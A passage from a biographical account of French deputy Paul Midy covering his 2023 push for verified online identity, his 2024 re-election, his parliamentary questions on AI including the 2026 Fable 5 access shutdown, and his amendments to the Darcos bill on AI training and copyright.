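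On free expression, the Green deputy Sabrina Sebaihi cited South Korea, which from 2007 made large websites check users' real identities to fight defamation. Five years later, its constitutional court struck down the law, finding that it harmed free expression and had not worked against online hate. Other deputies quoted a similar warning from CNIL, France's data-protection authority, that requiring people to declare their identity could harm free expression. Midy replied that people could still use a pseudonym, and that no European country gives anyone a right to remain anonymous to the authorities after breaking the law. The Korean case is still a serious problem for him, because people may keep quiet if they know they can be identified, even when they have done nothing illegal.

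EU law was another obstacle. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori of the far-right Rassemblement National argued that the EU's regulation on electronic identification prevents states from requiring a digital identity for online procedures. Midy could reply that his general target was voluntary, but the third stage would require new users to obtain certification before opening an ordinary account. Barrot said the government saw a serious risk of conflict with European law and preferred to pursue the idea at EU level.

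Midy withdrew the certification amendments on the evening of 5 October 2023, before any vote. About 180 deputies from Macron's coalition had signed at least one of them. He told the chamber that his side had enough votes to pass them that night, but that other groups had warned they might then oppose the whole bill, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 3e séance du jeudi 5 octobre 2023* (2023). Éric Bothorel, from Midy's own party, called out that they did not have the votes. Midy may have been right, as only 89 deputies voted on the identity article that evening, but several of his allies opposed him on the amendments.

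He did win a smaller measure minutes later, when the chamber voted 56 to 33 for a three-year trial he supported. *Amendement n° 914* (Alfandari, Albertini and colleagues, 2023) proposed the trial, in which volunteers would use France Identité to access all their public-service records.

### The question on artificial intelligence

In late May 2024 Midy asked Marina Ferrari, Barrot's successor, about artificial intelligence during questions to the government. Macron had gathered French AI specialists the week before, around the VivaTech trade fair, and most of Midy's question repeated what the president had announced.

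Midy said in *Intelligence artificielle* that AI could add a percentage point to France's annual economic growth. He counted more than 600 French AI start-ups, including Mistral AI, and praised the researchers of Paris-Saclay, in his constituency. But he argued that everyone would benefit only if the country trained "millions" of people over the following months and years. He listed lessons from lower secondary school onwards, public discussion sessions called Café IA, guides for businesses and nine university centres of excellence. He then asked what the government would do next.

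Midy gave no source for the extra point of growth, and he did not raise job losses, safety or regulation. Aurélien Pradié, a centre-right deputy, heckled Ferrari, saying that Midy had just read out a question she had written. There is no proof that she wrote it, but the question was friendly.

Ferrari answered that the nine centres would share €400 million for new academic posts and for attracting researchers, and that a €200 million programme would support training for future jobs. She said schools had revised their technology and media courses, and pupils of about 14 would learn about AI through Pix, a national test of digital skills. She also wanted to discuss with local authorities how to train the advisers who help people use digital services. She did not say how many people the government would train or by when.

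## Re-election, party office and artificial intelligence, 2024 to 2026

### The 2024 election

In the 2024 snap election, Midy faced Pierre Larrouturou, the candidate of the New Popular Front, the left-wing alliance that had replaced NUPES. Larrouturou led the first round on 30 June by 2,745 votes, but Midy won the second round a week later by 1,565 votes, up from a margin of 19 in 2022.

| Candidate | First round | Second round | Change |
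|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Midy (Renaissance) | 16,362 | 23,248 | +6,886 |
| Pierre Larrouturou (New Popular Front) | 19,107 | 21,683 | +2,576 |
| Laetitia Horvelin (Rassemblement National) | 7,692 | | |
| François Guy Trébulle (no major party) | 4,998 | | |
| Others | 2,222 | | |
| All valid votes | 50,381 | 44,931 | −5,450 |

Horvelin fell about 900 votes short of the 12.5% of registered voters needed to reach the second round. Even with all his own first-round voters and all of Trébulle's, Midy would have finished 323 votes behind Larrouturou's final total, so he also needed people who had backed Horvelin or minor candidates, or had not voted. Many others seem to have wanted neither man, since blank and spoiled ballots rose from 728 to 3,221.

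Midy lost the vote in Orsay, the town where he says he founded his first company, by 3,485 to 4,092. He came first at only two of its 12 polling stations, according to Mairie d'Orsay's *Elections Législatives 2éme tour 07 Juillet 2024* (2024). In the rest of the constituency he led by 2,172 votes.

### Posts since 2024

In his declaration of November 2025, Midy listed three new posts, all unpaid. He had sat on a national council on AI and digital affairs since July 2024. In October 2025 he became a vice-president of his parliamentary group and a member of Renaissance's executive bureau.

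The council's name suggests that it took over the work of the National Digital Council and added AI to it. Midy dated his seat from the month of his re-election, so he probably holds this one as a deputy too. With the two party posts, he rejoined the leadership of an organisation he had run as a salaried manager until 2022. He earned €70,191 net as a deputy in 2023, well below his pay there. The declaration has no entry for committee seats, and it is unclear which permanent committee he has sat on since 2024.

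In September 2026 Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister standing for president in 2027, put Midy and Agnès Pannier-Runacher, a former minister, in charge of his programme. Journal du Net's *Gabriel Attal désigne Agnès Pannier-Runacher et Paul Midy pour affiner son projet* (2026) called them two "historic" Macronists. Attal was trailing in the polls and hoped that debates and new proposals would revive his campaign. The job suits Midy, who had turned a Macron campaign promise into detailed tax proposals in 2023, but it is too early to tell how much of the programme will be his.

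### The question on Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic shut off two of its most powerful AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after launching them. The US Commerce Department, citing security concerns, had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered even citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as an escalation in US export controls, which had not reached this far into access to AI models before.

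A few days later, Midy told the Assembly that Donald Trump had barred non-Americans, and therefore Europeans, from the most capable AI in the world. He described the order correctly but left out that Americans had lost the model too. He then asked, in *Accès à Fable 5*, what the French would say if their nuclear deterrent, their Rafale fighter jets or their power stations depended on a decision by Trump. He said they would be aghast, and should be just as aghast about AI, because control of it would determine the country's growth, wages and ability to defend itself.

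Midy compared the choice facing France with General de Gaulle's decision in 1958 to build a nuclear bomb. He said everyone had laughed at de Gaulle, but France had built the bomb after 15 years and very large investments. He argued that France now had to take "the same type of decision", with the same effort, and asked what the government would do.

Roland Lescure, the economy minister, said the parallel was apt. He described Fable 5 as very powerful, potentially very useful and extremely dangerous, because France would suffer if someone used the model against it or cut off its access. He proposed building a "sovereign" French and European AI by investing in research, infrastructure and companies. He said France already had a champion that others envied, probably meaning Mistral AI, though he did not name it. That morning the prime minister had announced an extra €650 million for France 2030,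 the state's investment plan for new technologies.

Lescure's answer is the only source for the €650 million figure, and he did not break it down. Part of the money was for Choose France for Science, a scheme to attract researchers from abroad in AI and other fields. The announcement came so soon after the American order that the government had probably planned much of it already. The sum is therefore hard to treat as a response to Midy's question, or as a decision on the scale he was asking for.

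The comparison with the bomb is strongest when it comes to allies. In 1946 the US Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the first atomic bomb. The order of June 2026 likewise made no exception for friendly countries. Midy was right that a country that relies on another's technology has to live with the other's decisions, however good their relations.

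His history was less accurate, because earlier governments had begun the French nuclear programme. In April 1958, weeks before de Gaulle returned to power, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. France exploded its first bomb that February. Fifteen years is about right for the whole deterrent, which included missile submarines from the early 1970s, but the bomb took far less time after 1958 because earlier governments had already done so much of the work. France has no comparable head start over the leading American AI companies.

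A bigger difficulty is that a nuclear deterrent can work without matching the other side's. France never needed as many warheads as the Soviet Union, only enough to threaten unacceptable damage in return. But an AI model that was the best in the world two years ago may be of little use against a current one, and Midy complained that France could lose access to "the best models". Staying close to the leading models would mean spending heavily every year, indefinitely.

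When Midy mentioned the Rafale, René Pilato, the deputy whose legal challenge had overturned the Charente result in 2022, called out that some of the aircraft's components now came from abroad. Midy's argument for AI has the same weakness. The most advanced AI models mostly run on chips that American companies design and Taiwanese factories make, so a model trained in France could still depend on a decision in Washington. Europe would need its own supply of chips, or at least a reliable one, before a French model gave it the independence Midy wanted.

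On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored worldwide access to Fable 5, 18 days after the shutdown. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

It is also unclear how much the order had to do with foreigners. Several of Trump's technology advisers had been attacking Anthropic in public. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal campaign against the company or extreme concern for national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. If it was mostly a quarrel with one company, it is weaker evidence of American policy towards Europe than Midy assumed. French users could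 also still turn to other companies' models, since the order named only two. But they got Fable 5 back because American officials were satisfied, and no European government had a say, which is close to Midy's point.

### The Darcos bill

While Lescure was listing what a sovereign AI would need, the centrist deputy Erwan Balanant called out, "And respect for copyright!" The previous week, amendments from Midy and other Renaissance deputies had helped keep a bill on that subject from reaching the chamber.

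The bill's sponsor is Laure Darcos, a senator who lost to Villani in Midy's future constituency in 2017. It is meant to help authors, musicians and publishers who believe that a company trained an AI on their work but usually can't prove it, because companies keep their training data secret. Under the bill's single article, a court in a civil case would presume that the company had used a work if some indication made this plausible. The indication could come from the system's development, deployment or output.

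If a novelist found that a chatbot could reproduce passages from her book, she could show them to the court, and the company would then have to prove that it had not used the book. The company could still argue that its use was lawful under the EU exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. But she would no longer lose simply because she couldn't see the training data. The International Publishers Association expected the presumption to help rights holders negotiate payment from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI.

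The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, after a favourable opinion from the Conseil d'État. On 12 May the Assembly's conference of presidents, which sets the agenda, declined to schedule it, according to ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly*, which also described organised lobbying of the parliamentary groups. The culture committee nevertheless approved the bill unanimously and without changes, and the text was ready for the chamber on 2 June (Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) marks its article "not modified").

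A left-wing group had put the bill on the agenda for 11 June, a day reserved for its own proposals. Such days end at midnight, and any proposals deputies have not reached by then must wait for another slot. Deputies filed more than a hundred amendments beforehand, most of them from Renaissance, according to Electron Libre's *Darcos Bill*. The chamber did not reach the bill that day. The International Publishers Association wrongly reported that the Assembly had approved 110 amendments, when deputies had only filed them.

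### Midy's amendments

Midy filed at least nine amendments. The Assembly ruled one of them, *Amendement N° 85*, inadmissible under Article 40 of the constitution, which stops deputies from proposing measures that would cost the state money. Four of the amendments would have narrowed the presumption itself.

In *Amendement N° 27* (2026), Midy proposed removing deployment as a possible source of evidence. He argued that the company that supplies a model usually does not deploy it and has no control over what the deployer does. The distinction is reasonable, since a customer might connect a model to a library of articles that the model's maker never saw. The novelist in the example would lose little, because she could still use the chatbot's output as evidence. *Amendement N° 100* (2026) similarly exempted businesses that only host, integrate or distribute someone else's system.

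Under Midy's *Amendement N° 95* (2026), a company defending itself would not have to hand over its whole training corpus. It could instead produce a certificate from an accredited third party stating that the disputed work was not in the corpus. Midy noted that a corpus can contain several billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes; for the leading models the figure is now in the trillions. The certificate would protect trade secrets and spare courts an impossible search. However, the amendment set no standard for how the certifier should search, and the certificate's value would depend on the method used, since a corpus may hold extracts, translations or untitled copies of a work.

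*Amendement N° 91* (2026), the most restrictive of the four, would have limited the presumption to certain categories of work. Midy's list left out scientific writing, maps, software, lectures and speeches. Owners of these works would have kept their copyright but would have had to prove use in the ordinary way. Software is an especially large omission because companies use so much code to train AI. ActuIA reported that lobbyists had suggested limiting the bill to "quality" cultural content. Midy's list resembles that idea, but this does not prove that he took it from them.

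The remaining four would have left the presumption alone and added further articles to the law:

- With Éric Bothorel, who had contradicted him over the votes on digital identity in 2023, he asked for a government report within six months on whether the presumption was compatible with the EU directive on enforcing intellectual property (Midy and Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° 21*).
- A separate report, also due within six months, would have assessed the effect on France's appeal to AI companies (Midy, in *Amendement N° 49*).
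- Parliament would have reviewed the law after three years, in the light of court rulings and of negotiations between the two industries (Midy, in *Amendement N°77*).
- The government would have had to ask the European Commission to revise the EU copyright directive, clarify the exception for data mining and create a European system for sharing revenue with rights holders (Midy, in *Amendement N° 110*).

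Other amendments raised broader economic objections. According to one, the presumption would favour large foreign companies, which can afford lawsuits, over small French ones (Assemblée nationale). According to another, companies would remove French works from their training data to avoid being sued, leaving AI systems with less knowledge of the French language and its culture (Assemblée nationale). Both effects are possible, but large foreign companies would also be the most attractive targets for a lawsuit, and an author who receives nothing for the use of a book may not mind its removal.

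### The rights holders' reply and the November debate

Rights holders saw the exercise as obstruction. Scam, a society that represents authors, accused Attal of organising the bill's "abandonment" with the culture minister's approval (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). Adami (2026), which collects royalties for performers, complained that the opponents had offered no proposal of their own and had shown no wish to guarantee artists fair pay.

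The second complaint is too strong when applied to Midy, because he did propose a European system for sharing revenue. His proposal would not have given artists anything soon, since it only required the government to ask the Commission for a revision, and a new directive takes years. Electron Libre's *Presumption of Use* raised a harder question for the AI industry about how else a rights holder is supposed to prove that a company used a work. Midy's amendments offer no good answer, because his certificate would help a company rebut the presumption but would not help an author establish use.

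The charge of obstruction is harder to judge. His four narrowing amendments raised real legal questions, and a deputy with those concerns would have had good reason to file them. It is less clear why he needed both a review clause and two separate reports with the same deadline. When debate must end at midnight, each additional amendment can take up time whatever its merits, as an experienced deputy would have known.

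The bill got another chance on 19 November, a day reserved for the Socialists, but by then it had slipped to seventh on their agenda (Burnod, 2026, *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur*). On 18 November the culture committee backed a compromise amendment. Deputies from the Rassemblement National then filed a series of changes to it, which Burnod described as another attempt to slow the bill down, after the one by Midy's group.

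Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reported on 20 November that deputies had again run out of time before reaching the bill. The Senate has passed it, but the Assembly has neither adopted nor rejected it, so it is not law. If the Assembly accepts the compromise, the bill will have to go back to the Senate, because the two houses will have approved different texts.

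### AI regulation and risk

In both of his questions to the government on AI, Midy was mainly concerned with national strength. In May 2024 he asked about growth and training, and in June 2026 about access to the best models. He described the danger of France having to do without Fable 5, while Lescure raised the possibility that someone might use it against France. Midy did not mention safety testing or the loss of human control over AI in either question. Two short questions cannot settle what he thinks about those subjects, since they leave out his speeches in other debates, committee hearings and interviews.

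Midy came closest to a position on the EU's AI Act in his amendment on the copyright directive. The Act already requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Midy wanted the EU to harmonise companies' transparency duties on copyright, which suggests he accepts some regulation of AI as long as it applies across Europe.

Midy wanted to take the matter of the Darcos bill to Brussels, whereas in 2023 he had pressed for a French rule on verified social media accounts despite the risk of a conflict with EU law. The earlier rule would have fallen mostly on large foreign platforms, while the Darcos bill would also affect French AI companies.
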